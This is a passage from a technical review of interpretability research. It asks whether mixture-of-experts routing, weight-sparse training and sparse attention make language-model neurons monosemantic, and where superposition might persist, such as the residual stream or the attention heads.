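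The disagreement may come from how each study decides that an expert is active. Ye and colleagues count every token for which the expert has the highest routing score. Herbst and colleagues choose texts by the update that the expert writes to the residual stream, because they argue that an expert can receive a token and add almost nothing. An expert that received colons, dates, medical terms and LaTeX brackets, but wrote a large update only for the brackets, would look mixed in the first study and specialized in the second.

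Both descriptions of such an expert would be correct. To test whether the small updates that don't fit its description can be ignored, one could remove only those updates and measure how much the loss increases.

### Has the mixing moved into the routing?

The clearest sign that polysemanticity is relocated comes from Monet. Its experts can look specialized because each combines two halves, but every half belongs to 512 experts. The low chess scores suggest that the neurons in these halves are at least as mixed as those of a dense model. But nobody has tested Monet's experts and neurons on the same task, so this is an inference from two separate studies.

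In ordinary mixtures, routing seems to have made neurons more monosemantic on the tokens they receive. Each expert may still handle several unrelated concepts, and the sequence of experts a token passes through identifies its meaning more precisely than any single expert does. Dense networks can use combinations of neurons in the same way. In the earlier example with four neurons and six features, each neuron responded to three features, but each pair of neurons identified one. If mixed experts work like this, part of the information about concepts is now encoded in combinations of experts.

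But an expert that responds to several concepts doesn't prove that the mixing moved there from neurons. A dense layer has no experts to compare it with, and all its neurons taken as one group would respond to everything. To show relocation, researchers would have to train a dense model and a mixture of experts on the same text to the same loss, identify features that the dense neurons mix, and find where the mixture of experts separates them. Shuffling the routing choices among tokens that activate the same neuron could then show how much later layers rely on the choice of expert to tell those features apart.

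## Does removing most connections produce single-purpose parts?

A mixture of experts limits which neurons process a token, but each of those neurons still reads the whole residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) limited the connections instead. They trained language models in which as few as one in a thousand weights is nonzero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few places. For some simple tasks, they found circuits small enough to describe completely. Researchers who later replicated the work argue that such circuits can misrepresent what the model computes. Most units in these models remain unexplained.

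### Why few connections might discourage mixing

The individual numbers in the residual stream, called *channels*, normally have no meaning by themselves, because the network would work just as well with rotated axes. Limiting the number of nonzero weights changes this, because most rotations require more of them. If a feature lies on one channel, a neuron needs one weight to read it. After a 45-degree rotation, the feature lies along (0.71, 0.71) across two channels, and the neuron needs two weights. If the feature is spread over 100 channels, every neuron that reads it needs 100 weights. Limiting nonzero weights therefore gives the residual stream a privileged basis, while limiting neuron activity does not.

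They also make it harder to spread features over neurons, which takes more connections than giving each feature its own neuron. In the earlier example, four neurons represent six features and each feature activates two neurons, so there are 12 connections into the neurons and 12 out. Six dedicated neurons would need only six of each. The two extra neurons don't count towards the limit, which applies only to nonzero weights.

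Sparse weights mainly penalize spreading one feature over several neurons, and only indirectly penalize putting several features on one neuron. A neuron that fires on both Korean text and HTTP requests needs one incoming connection for each, the same total as two separate neurons would need. Merging the two neurons even saves an outgoing connection if later layers can process both features the same way, or if the activity of other neurons distinguishes them.

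*The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, written by one of the paper's authors, gives a related reason for the method. Features that overlap in a dense network create *interference weights*, which are useless connections between features. Sparse weights rule these out, provided that the neurons and channels are themselves the features, which the experiments have to establish.

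### Training with almost no weights

Jermyn and colleagues removed connections at random before training, which hurt performance. Gao and colleagues instead select connections during training. After every training step, they keep the weights that are largest in magnitude in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Keeping two of four weights, for example, turns (0.9, −0.05, 0.3, −0.7) into (0.9, 0, 0, −0.7). Zeroed weights still receive updates, so a connection can return if its update is large enough. The models start dense, and the number of nonzero weights allowed falls steadily over the first half of training.

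The models differ from ordinary transformers in other ways too:

- At most about a quarter of the values at each point inside a layer may be nonzero.
- Layer normalization gives way to a version that rescales the vector without subtracting its mean, so zeros stay zero.
- A separate dense table predicts the next token from the current one alone, so the sparse weights don't have to store common word pairs.

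Most of the models have eight layers and 2,048 residual channels. They learned from Python code that other OpenAI models had written.

The researchers then made 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it. The search learns an on/off switch for every *node*, which is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. Switched-off nodes are fixed at their average activation over ordinary training text, which is called *mean ablation*. Within a task, the same nodes stay on for all prompts and tokens.

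The search minimizes the task loss plus a penalty for each node it keeps. Unless stated otherwise, circuits had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the correct answer. The researchers measured a circuit's size by counting its *edges*, the nonzero weights that connect its nodes.

### A circuit that closes strings

Python code can enclose text in single or double quotes, but the closing quote must match the opening one. In one sparse model, a circuit of 12 nodes and nine edges matches the quotes almost perfectly.

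The circuit includes an attention head, which combines information from earlier tokens. The head computes a *key* and a *value* for each earlier token and a *query* for the current one. The larger the product of query and key, the more of that token's value the head copies to the current position. The main parts of the circuit are:

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| First neuron in the first MLP layer | Is positive on both kinds of opening quote |
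| Second neuron in the first MLP layer | Is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one |
| Key channel in a later attention head | Reads the first neuron's output and marks where the opening quote is |
| Query channel in the same head | Has a constant positive value at the last token |
| Value channel in the same head | Reads the second neuron's output and carries the type of quote |

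Suppose the code contains an opening double quote followed by a word. The key is large at the quote and small at the word, so the head copies the quote's value. That value is positive, which makes a closing double quote more likely. After an opening single quote, the value is negative and the model predicts a closing single quote.

Gao and colleagues also tested parts of this description on ordinary code. Holding the query constant raised the model's loss by 0.000026 nats per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147, so the constant accounts for about 82% of the query's effect on loss.

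The two neurons, the key-query pair, and the value channel have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 may serve other purposes, so the circuit shows only what these units do when the model closes a string.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes one or two brackets at the end of a list. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all preceding tokens, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. If this account is right, a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close only one bracket. The full model made this mistake. An unmatched bracket in a comment also led it to close two brackets after a flat list.

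These predictions are better evidence than the circuit's low loss, because the researchers checked them on the unpruned model with inputs the search had never used. However, dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so the failure isn't specific to this circuit. The researchers also had to simplify the circuit by hand to describe it, removing parts that looked redundant and rescaling others to compensate. They warn that this can hide superposition.

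### How much smaller are the circuits?

On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code. Deleting only a task's circuit severely damaged the sparse model's performance on that task.

Counting edges can make a sparse model look simpler even when a person has just as many units to understand. If a circuit has three channels and four neurons that read them, a dense model has 12 edges between them, while a sparse model in which each neuron reads one channel has four. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image model and continued training it to recover accuracy. The circuits for recognizing single classes then had about three and nine times fewer weights, respectively, which is roughly what one would expect from removing weights throughout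 the model. But they had slightly more nodes than before.

Sparse training seems to do more than remove connections. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated the comparison between sparse and dense models on children's stories and measured circuits in nodes. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

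If the total number of weights stays the same, allowing fewer nonzero ones produces smaller circuits but raises the model's loss. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has both smaller circuits and lower loss, because it has more possible places for each connection and fewer connections per neuron. By contrast, training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

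Gao and colleagues could not keep these benefits in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still list this as a limitation in their 2026 survey.

### The cost of zeros

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as a dense model of similar ability. A graphics processor takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number unless the software skips the zeros, and skipping scattered zeros is inefficient. The fastest circuits on these processors work on solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, those circuits perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip.

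Training is also inefficient because the method computes an update for every weight, including those it will set to zero, and many neurons stop activating. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help but think sparse models can never match the hardware efficiency of dense ones. They therefore consider it infeasible to train the most capable models this way.

They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two side by side with *bridges*, small networks that translate activations from one model to the other before every attention and MLP layer. Training rewards accurate translation, and also good text prediction when activations cross from one model to the other partway through.

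A sparse four-layer model had a channel that indicates whether a quote is single or double. In one test, the researchers gave this model and the dense model a string with a double quote, set the channel as if the quote were single, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to predict a single quote. The effect was weaker in a second test, where they changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon.

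These results show that the dense model represents the same information in a direction the bridge can find, but not that it computes this information the way the sparse model does. A simple classifier trained on the dense model's activations might find a similar direction without any sparse model.

### Can a pruned circuit mislead?

A search over thousands of switches may find a set of nodes that does a task differently from the full model. Gao and colleagues argue that this is unlikely. Freezing nodes at their averages can put the network in an unusual state, but they expect this to harm performance much more often than it helps.

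Drori, who did the replication during a research fellowship at Anthropic, tested this with a nonsensical task. The original task was to continue a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she". In the altered version, the correct word was "is" for a man and "when" for a woman. There was no reason to expect the full model to compute this, but the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the correct word a probability above 0.95. The original task needed about 10. The search therefore favors computations the model has learned, but it can also construct others from the model's parts.

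Drori found differences inside circuits for sensible tasks too. In the full model, one attention head attended mainly to the person's name. The pruned circuit had no key or query nodes, so its head gave equal weight to every token. It still worked because its values were large only on names. In another circuit, a node was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names after pruning. Someone who studied only the pruned circuits would misdescribe what both parts do in the full model.

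Drori also tested whether circuits behave like the full model on new inputs. The prompts had the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", with "him" as the correct next word. The search for circuits used only prompts in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by using either the first person's gender or the opposite of the second person's. Drori ran the search 100 times on one model, and 77 runs reached the required loss. When both people had the same gender, many of the resulting circuits gave the correct word a probability near zero, while the full model gave it 0.81 on average.

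Normalization explains part of the problem. Suppose the full model produces a vector of length 50, to which many nodes together contribute 10 units in favor of the correct word. Rescaling the vector to length 1 reduces that contribution to 0.2. Now suppose a circuit keeps only nodes that contribute 2 units, and its whole vector has length 4. After rescaling, their contribution is 0.5, so removing most of the model has made the remaining evidence stronger. When Drori held the rescaling at the full model's values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. This made circuits from a larger model generalize better, but circuits from a smaller model generalize worse.

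The objection applies less directly to the published OpenAI circuits than it may seem. Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their average value because this gave smaller circuits, but later suggested that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. Drori also limits the conclusion to the search method. The tests do not show whether sparse training makes the underlying model easier to understand.

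Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fail *causal scrubbing*, a stricter standard under which researchers should be able to replace an irrelevant node's activation with any value it takes on ordinary text, not just its average. Deleting the circuit from the full model is a useful check, but it can't detect every error that Drori found. For example, the attention head that looked at names could be essential in both the full model and the circuit, yet work differently in each.

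In the comments on Drori's post, a researcher who works on decomposing network weights reported similar problems with that method. A search can remove important nodes whose effects cancel out, leaving a small circuit that still produces the desired output. The commenter recommended testing a circuit by removing many random or deliberately unfavorable subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes. A faithful circuit should still work no matter which of those nodes are removed.

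Zhang tried two other safeguards on the image models. The first prevents normalization from amplifying a circuit more than it would in the full model. Without it, heavily pruned models would have appeared to have smaller circuits. The second tests a circuit by pruning the model without retraining it, then restoring some of the removed weights. Restoring weights inside the original circuit for a class reversed most of the damage to that class, far more than restoring the same number of weights elsewhere. Nobody has reported the same test on the sparse language models.

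### Explaining single weights

A circuit describes what a connection does in one task, but the same connection may matter in other tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked whether one short description can predict when a weight matters across all ordinary text.

The researchers set one MLP weight to zero and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs, each of which checks nearby tokens for some pattern, such as whether the current token is a number. To score a program, they removed the weight everywhere, then restored its effect only where the program detected the pattern. They also tested restoring it only where the program did not detect the pattern.

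Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the pattern occurs reduces that rise to 0.0001, the program accounts for 90% of the weight's effect. If restoring it only at the other positions leaves a rise of 0.0009, 10% of the effect occurs outside the pattern. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, so here it is 0.9. A weight counts as interpretable if its score is at least 0.75 and the pattern occurs at no more than half of all positions.

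The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed on new text. The stricter test requires a high average score over ten samples, clearly above what an uninterpretable weight would get.

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

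The study's ICML 2026 listing, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, which is consistent with the single-sample results. The stricter test lowers all the figures but makes the difference between sparse and dense models clearer.

Some of that difference arises because a single weight matters less in a dense model, so its effect may be too small to measure reliably, whatever its function. The sparse models still did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size, though few dense weights had large effects. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed the stricter test.

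The figures may be too low because the programs can check only simple patterns in nearby text. For one weight in a circuit that closes strings, the best program that used only the current token scored −0.98. When programs could also use the eight preceding tokens, the best score rose to 0.83. A weight that depends on the meaning of a whole sentence would fail even if its function were simple. The choice of language model also changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, though the sparse models always did better.

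A neuron can have interpretable weights without being monosemantic. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model fires mainly on numbers and has nine incoming weights. Different weights matter for numbers with one, two or three digits, so describing them adds detail to a neuron that already has a clear theme. But a neuron that fires on both Korean text and HTTP requests could have an equally clear weight for each, and both weights would count as interpretable.

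The speech-verb neuron mentioned earlier, from Drori's sparse model, is more complicated. Of its 86 incoming weights, 66 had effects too small to measure. Of the other 20, six matter on speech verbs such as "said", three on verbs such as "thought", seven on commas and periods, and four on "would" and "could" or on narrower patterns. Some of these weights did not pass individually. So a neuron can combine many different signals even in a model with few connections.

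### Removing connections from existing models

Starting from a trained model would avoid much of the computation that sparse training requires, but the results depend on the method of removing connections. Zhang's method deletes the weights that seem least important and then retrains the rest. This made the weights easier to divide into separate groups. At 70% sparsity, a measure of how much better the weights separate than randomly shuffled ones rose from 0.27 to 0.54. But neither the circuits nor the neurons became simpler than in the original model.

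Training may explain the difference from Gao and colleagues' result. A trained dense network has already spread its features over many units, and deleting weak weights doesn't require it to rearrange those features. Gao and colleagues' models have to learn under a limit on nonzero weights. But they also have far fewer nonzero weights, process code instead of images, and use a different normalization, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Zhang also describes work by Yan and colleagues, who rewrote a trained network's weights as products of sparse matrices and found smaller circuits that were equally faithful.

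*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) removes connections between tokens instead of between neurons. Each attention head has a gate for every pair of tokens, and the probability that the gate opens depends on the query and key. Further training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the loss below a chosen limit.

The method worked on models with up to 7 billion parameters. In the largest, only 0.44% of the connections between tokens stayed open, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. In GPT-2, 0.22% stayed open, and the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. Circuits in the sparse models had 5 to 97 times fewer token connections. As with sparse weights, some of this reduction follows from having fewer connections everywhere. The number of attention heads in a circuit, which is more informative, fell by a factor of 1.4 to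 4.5.

This makes it easier to see how information moves between tokens, but it does not constrain the MLP neurons. Draye and colleagues trained a separate decomposition to find features in the MLP layers and did not test whether the neurons had become more single-purpose.

### Are the units monosemantic?

Gao and colleagues' models contain some units that look monosemantic on all ordinary code. For example, the output of the attention head in the string circuit is positive inside strings with double quotes, negative inside strings with single quotes, and near zero elsewhere, and this pattern holds even at moderate levels of activation. But the researchers chose this example because it is unusually clean, and they say other nodes in their circuits are not monosemantic. In more complex tasks, concepts are often still spread over several nodes that also do other things, though much less than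 in dense models.

There is little evidence about typical units. Gao and colleagues describe randomly chosen nodes as somewhat interpretable, based on examples from the top and bottom 5% of their activations. They give no score for random neurons and no blinded comparison with a dense model. The three circuits they explained in detail were ones that looked simple, and each took about a day of work. In a LessWrong announcement that shares the paper's title, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the team says that large parts of the models' computation remain unexplained.

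Small circuits don't show that neurons have a single purpose, because a neuron in a small circuit can have other functions elsewhere. Arora and colleagues found that neurons in ordinary language models give circuits about as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features, but this doesn't show that ordinary neurons are monosemantic.

A node's strength can also carry information that a simple label leaves out. One node in the bracket circuit has different values outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list, so its strengths represent degrees of one property, nesting depth. When the researchers replaced every node in their circuits with a two-level switch, some circuits still worked and others did not.

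The published evidence suggests that removing most connections produces single-purpose parts for selected tasks, and a larger share of explainable connections than in dense models, but does not make every unit monosemantic. Gao and colleagues offer two explanations for the mixing that remains. A network may benefit from spreading features across a few nodes, however many nodes it has. Or the models may be too narrow, since they have thousands of units per layer, while large sparse autoencoders have millions.

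## Which parts of the network can still mix features?

Most methods constrain only the MLP neurons, so the network can still mix features in its attention heads, its residual stream and its token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. In their SoLU paper, Elhage and colleagues expected the pressure towards superposition to be even stronger in the embeddings and residual stream than in MLP layers, because features have no privileged basis there to align with. Gao and colleagues limit the number of nonzero weights throughout the network, including in the attention heads and token embeddings.

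### Clean neurons in a crowded stream

In Korznikov and colleagues' main model, each MLP layer has N = 8,192 neurons, but the residual stream they write to has only d = 256 dimensions. Many of the neurons' output vectors must therefore overlap.

The *Welch bound* says how much. Suppose every vector has length 1, and put all their dot products in an N × N matrix. The eigenvalues of this matrix add up to N. At most d of them are nonzero, because the vectors have only d coordinates, so the squares of the eigenvalues add up to at least N²/d. The squares of all the dot products have the same total. Taking away the N dot products of vectors with themselves and dividing by the N(N − 1) that remain gives the smallest possible average squared overlap, (N − d)/(d(N − 1)). The largest absolute cosine can't be below the square root of that average:

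√((N − d)/(d(N − 1))) = √(7,936/(256 × 8,191)) ≈ 0.06

This is the best case. Among 8,192 random directions, a typical pair also overlaps by about 0.06, but the largest of the 34 million overlaps would be about a third. Adding the neurons of the other four layers hardly changes the bound, which never exceeds 1/√d, or 0.0625. Lowering it much would require a wider stream.

Superposition can therefore remain in the stream even if every neuron is monosemantic. But the bound applies to output vectors, and several of these may represent the same feature. One neuron might fire on "hungry" and another on "picnic", and both might write the same vector, which makes "eat" more likely. The stream would then carry one feature from two neurons. If the 8,192 neurons wrote only 256 different features, the stream could keep them all separate, but nobody has counted how many they write.

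### Why the overlap may be harmless

Interference depends on how many features are active at once. Suppose eight neurons fire with a strength of 1, and a later neuron reads one of them with a dot product. Each of the other seven adds an error of about 0.06 in either direction, for a typical total of 0.06 × √7, or about 0.16. A later neuron with a negative offset can filter out an error of that size. If all 8,192 neurons fired equally strongly, the typical error would be about 5.6, far larger than the signal.

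But errors build up across layers. With eight active neurons in each of five layers, the typical error is about 0.4. A ReLU removes the false readings that negative overlaps cause, but at most 2d directions (512 here) can have no positive overlaps with one another.

How much overlap a network can tolerate also depends on how it reads the stream. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that can recover every combination of k active features needs a width that grows almost as fast as k². Methods that search for a sparse solution can succeed with a width proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor. Limiting the number of active neurons therefore also makes the stream easier to read, although it doesn't separate the directions.

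Token embeddings overlap for the same reason as output vectors, since a vocabulary usually has tens of thousands of tokens. But each position starts with one token, so no other embedding interferes with it at first. Interference can begin once attention layers copy information about earlier tokens into that position.

Overlapping features in the residual stream are less of a problem for researchers if each neuron represents a single feature. Researchers can then describe the MLP layers' contribution using which neurons fired, how strongly, and each neuron's output vector, without having to infer it from the stream. They still need to explain what the embeddings and attention heads contribute, and which parts of the stream later layers use.

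### Mixed coordinates without mixed features

A network can make the same predictions with a rotated residual stream, so calling one of the stream's coordinates polysemantic describes the choice of axes rather than the network. The same applies to the values inside an attention head, which pass through only linear operations on their way to the stream. "Polysemantic neuron" therefore has no clear meaning in either place. Whether the directions of different features overlap is still a meaningful question, because rotation doesn't change the angles between them.

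In practice, training does make some coordinates of the residual stream different from the rest. Tim Dettmers had found that a few coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any others. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature should spread over many coordinates. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause of these large values in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at some point.

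They also calculated the kurtosis of the numbers in each token's vector. If features lie in random directions, these numbers should look like samples from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The real vectors had a much higher kurtosis, but after a random rotation it was almost exactly 3.

The researchers then tested possible causes:

- They replaced layer normalization with a version that treats all directions alike. The extreme values remained.
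- They rotated all the matrices of a trained model. Its loss barely changed, so rounding errors in the finished model could not explain the special axes.
- They trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. The loss was about the same as before, but the kurtosis in the stream fell to 3. When all layers shared one rotation, the extreme values reappeared in the coordinates that the layers used for their calculations. When every read and write had its own rotation, only small traces remained.

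The third experiment suggests that the layers produce the effect together when they share a set of axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspected, but did not prove, that the cause was Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales the update for each weight separately. A later replication in a 12-million-parameter model supports their suspicion. Training with plain gradient descent, which doesn't rescale each update separately, left the stream without a privileged basis.

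The stream's coordinates are therefore partly privileged in ordinary models, but a few extreme coordinates don't show that each coordinate represents one feature. The rotated models performed just as well, so the alignment looks like a side effect of training. Sparse weights favor alignment more strongly, and Gao and colleagues found that the kurtosis of the stream rises as they remove more weights.

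### Features spread across attention heads

Each attention head has its own pattern of attention between tokens, so it is a separate unit that can meaningfully be called polysemantic. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2" but also help with acronyms and copying. A single behavior may also be spread over several heads. Under the *attention superposition* hypothesis, a layer uses combinations of heads to carry out more such behaviors than it has heads.

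The early evidence was weak. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports that the researchers who proposed the idea later doubted that their first toy example was a case of it. The paper looked for examples in real models and often found many heads that seemed to do the same thing, but those heads could be redundant.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a better toy example. The researchers invented five attention behaviors, each with its own head, and trained a model to reproduce them with two heads. The model arranged the five behaviors much as small networks arrange features that share dimensions. This happened mainly when each behavior moved only a little information. But the model received the five correct attention patterns as input and only had to combine them, so the experiment doesn't show that a network would learn to compute such patterns itself.

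Real models provide more direct evidence. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found a feature for being inside a question that starts with "Which", and three heads each accounted for more than 10% of its variation. He et al. trained replacements for attention layers in which each head can write in only one direction. For a model with 12 heads per layer, the replacement layer had about 6,000 heads, with 64 active for each token. About a quarter of the learned heads were spread over several of the original heads.

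In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues decomposed attention in an 18-layer model into 100,000 features, each of which could use any weighted combination of a layer's heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The restricted features also connected seemingly unrelated tokens more often. The researchers consider this moderate evidence for attention superposition.

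The researchers also trained one sparse autoencoder on two layers together, and it needed only about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders. They take this as significant evidence that some features span layers. However, duplication could also halve the number, because a feature present in both layers counts twice with separate autoencoders and once with a joint one. Duplication is plausible here because they picked these layers for both having clear induction heads, which continue repeated text.

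An attention head may still have natural axes. To compute how strongly one token attends to another, the head multiplies their vectors by a matrix that combines its query and key weights. Rotating the head's internal coordinates doesn't change this matrix or its *singular vectors*, two sets of perpendicular directions that the matrix pairs one to one. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) examined how many singular vectors account for a head's attention. In a toy model, a few were enough only when relevant features were present. In Pythia, an ordinary language model, the number needed generally fell during training.

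But a matrix of rank r has only r pairs of singular vectors. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) points out that a head could recognize more than r concepts by using a different small combination of these pairs for each concept. If so, a single pair can also mix several concepts.

The studies show that attention heads can mix features. But because all of these language models were trained in the ordinary way, the studies don't show that training MLP neurons to be monosemantic moves more features into the attention heads.

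### Neurons that depend on the stream

The best direct evidence of relocation comes from Anthropic's experiments with extreme activation sparsity. Anthropic's 2024 updates, which the researchers ask readers to treat as preliminary, describe one neuron from each of two one-layer models.

One rarely active neuron responded mainly to three kinds of text: "it's", "and/", and phrases such as "many of". No other neuron in the layer distinguished between them. The model still made sensible predictions because its output also depends on the residual stream, which carries the current token. Suppose the neuron adds 4 to the scores of "'s", "/" and "of", and the token "it" adds another 4 to "'s". The scores are then 8, 4 and 4, which gives "'s" a probability of 96% among the three.

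The neuron is still polysemantic, but the information that separates its meanings has moved. In ordinary superposition, other neurons in the layer provide this information, but here it comes from the residual stream, where it is harder to find. Anthropic considers this worse than superposition within the layer. The notes don't cover how often neurons in ordinary models depend on the stream this way.

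The researchers then trained a model in which the MLP layer's output replaced the stream, so the current token could no longer help distinguish a neuron's meanings. This model performed much worse, and its neurons still mixed features. One neuron fired weakly on personal pronouns and strongly on the "m" in "diplomacy". When it fired weakly, the model predicted words such as "was" and "had", and when it fired strongly, the model predicted "acy". A trained network can therefore use how strongly a neuron fires to separate unrelated meanings, even when no other neuron is active.

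### Four tests for relocation

These examples suggest how to look for mixing that a training method has left behind or moved.

The "diplomacy" neuron would look monosemantic if we examined only its strongest examples, because the pronouns appear only among its weak activations. A test should therefore sample examples from every level of activation, and from both signs for units that can be negative.

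In SoLU models, normalization enlarged small activations that evaluators had not seen. Most other transformers normalize the residual stream at the input to each layer, so the same contribution from a neuron has a larger effect when the rest of the vector is small. Researchers should therefore measure a neuron's contribution after normalization.

Researchers can remove everything except the interpreted units and measure the loss. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.50, which rises to 3.00 without its MLP layers. If the loss is 1.65 when only the neurons with good descriptions remain, those neurons account for 90% of the layers' reduction in loss. The other 10% may come from mixed neurons or from clean ones that nobody has described, so researchers still have to inspect it. Korznikov and colleagues' search for circuits did not restrict what the attention heads and embeddings could carry. Gao and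 colleagues' search also covered attention heads and the residual stream, but only on selected tasks, not on ordinary code as a whole.

One test is to train sparse autoencoders on the unconstrained parts of the constrained model and on the same parts of an ordinary model, then compare the results. The two models should have the same loss and stream width, and the autoencoders should have the same number of directions. If the constrained model's stream is harder to decompose, mixing may have moved there, or the stream may just carry more features. To distinguish these, one would have to check whether features that shared neurons in the ordinary model now overlap in the constrained model's stream. The Sparse Transformer and the dense model that matches its loss would suit this test, since both have streams of 256 dimensions.

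However, autoencoders are not a fully reliable way to find the features a network uses. The autoencoder that poorly matched the Sparse Transformer's real output vectors still reproduced the layer's output with a normalized error of only 3.8%, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that an autoencoder has found those features. Korznikov and colleagues also tried other types of autoencoder and other sparsity levels, but the match was hardly ever better and sometimes worse.

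The published work on these training methods covers the tests only in part:

| Training method | What it constrains | Where mixing could persist | Has anyone tested for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative starting offsets | Starting values of MLP neurons | A leftover group of polysemantic neurons | Yes, in toy networks |
| SoLU with layer normalization | Competition between MLP neurons | Weak activations that normalization enlarges | Partly, with an informal count for one neuron |
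| Extreme activation sparsity | Number of active MLP neurons | A neuron's strength, or a neuron combined with the stream | Yes, but with only two published examples |
| TopK (Sparse Transformer) | Number of active MLP neurons | Embeddings, stream and attention heads | No, only the neurons themselves |
| L1 penalty in large models | Total activity of MLP neurons | Opposite signs, and tokens with many active neurons | No |
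| Codebooks | Outputs of attention heads or MLP layers | Neurons before the codebook | No |
| Parity bottleneck | Input to MLP layers | Opposite signs of a direction, MLP neurons and attention heads | Partly: opposite signs usually had unrelated meanings |
| Monet | Which pairs of half-experts are active | Neurons that many experts share | Indirectly, through low neuron scores in chess |
| MoE-X | Which experts are active, favoring sparse ones | Neurons that match no listed property, and attention heads | No |
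| Ordinary mixtures of experts | Which experts are active | Whole experts, whose meaning may depend on routing paths | Partly, but not by tracing features from a matched dense model |
| Sparse weights | Connections throughout the network | Small groups of nodes that share concepts | Partly, by removing nodes on selected tasks |
| Sparse attention | Connections between tokens | MLP neurons and the stream | No |

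Sparse weights constrain the most parts of the network, but they restrict what each layer reads from and writes to the residual stream, not how many of the stream's channels are active. The constraints may work better in combination. Gao and colleagues found that with sparser weights, more units could be active at once before features became mixed. They suggest that routing between experts could let a model have more nonzero weights without computing in superposition, because it would use only some of them on each token.

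## Does a capable network need to mix features, and what does preventing it cost?

Bricken and colleagues doubted that any change of architecture could make a language model fully monosemantic. The argument that capable networks have to mix features has four premises:

1. A capable network uses more features than it has neurons.
2. Most of these features are sparse, so only a few are active on any one input.
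3. Sharing neurons among sparse features gives a lower loss than leaving some features out.
4. Training finds solutions that share neurons.

If all four premises are true, a well-trained network will mix features. But the argument assumes the network's width is fixed. A layer wide enough to give every feature its own neuron would make the first premise false, so whether a network needs to mix features also depends on the resources the extra width would require.

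### How many features, and how sparse?

The main support for the first premise comes from sparse autoencoders. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) cites about 12 million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. The researchers who found them thought the full number was probably orders of magnitude higher. By comparison, an MLP layer in a large dense model has tens of thousands of neurons.

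However, a network may not use every feature that researchers can find in it. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, prove that a linear probe can detect combinations of features even in a wide layer with random weights. If the layer's input represents "in French" and "about cooking", a probe on its neurons can detect "in French and about cooking", although nobody trained the layer to combine them. They therefore urge caution about how many autoencoder features a model uses.

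The two papers also disagree about sparsity. Adler and Shavit treat it as established in large models, while Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether even a significant fraction of features are sparse. If many features are often active together, sharing neurons causes frequent errors, and the third premise no longer applies to those features. That would weaken the case for mixing, but a layer with one neuron per feature would still need the same width.

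### Computing with shared neurons

Most of the toy models described earlier only store features and read them back, but a real layer also has to compute new features from old ones. Hänni and colleagues study a simple case, the *universal AND*. The input is a list of m yes-or-no features, only a few of which are on at once, and a linear readout of the neurons has to indicate, for any given pair of features, whether both are on.

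The obvious way to detect when two features are on together is to give each pair its own neuron, which computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). This equals 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. Each neuron is monosemantic, but 1,000 features would require 499,500 neurons, one for each pair.

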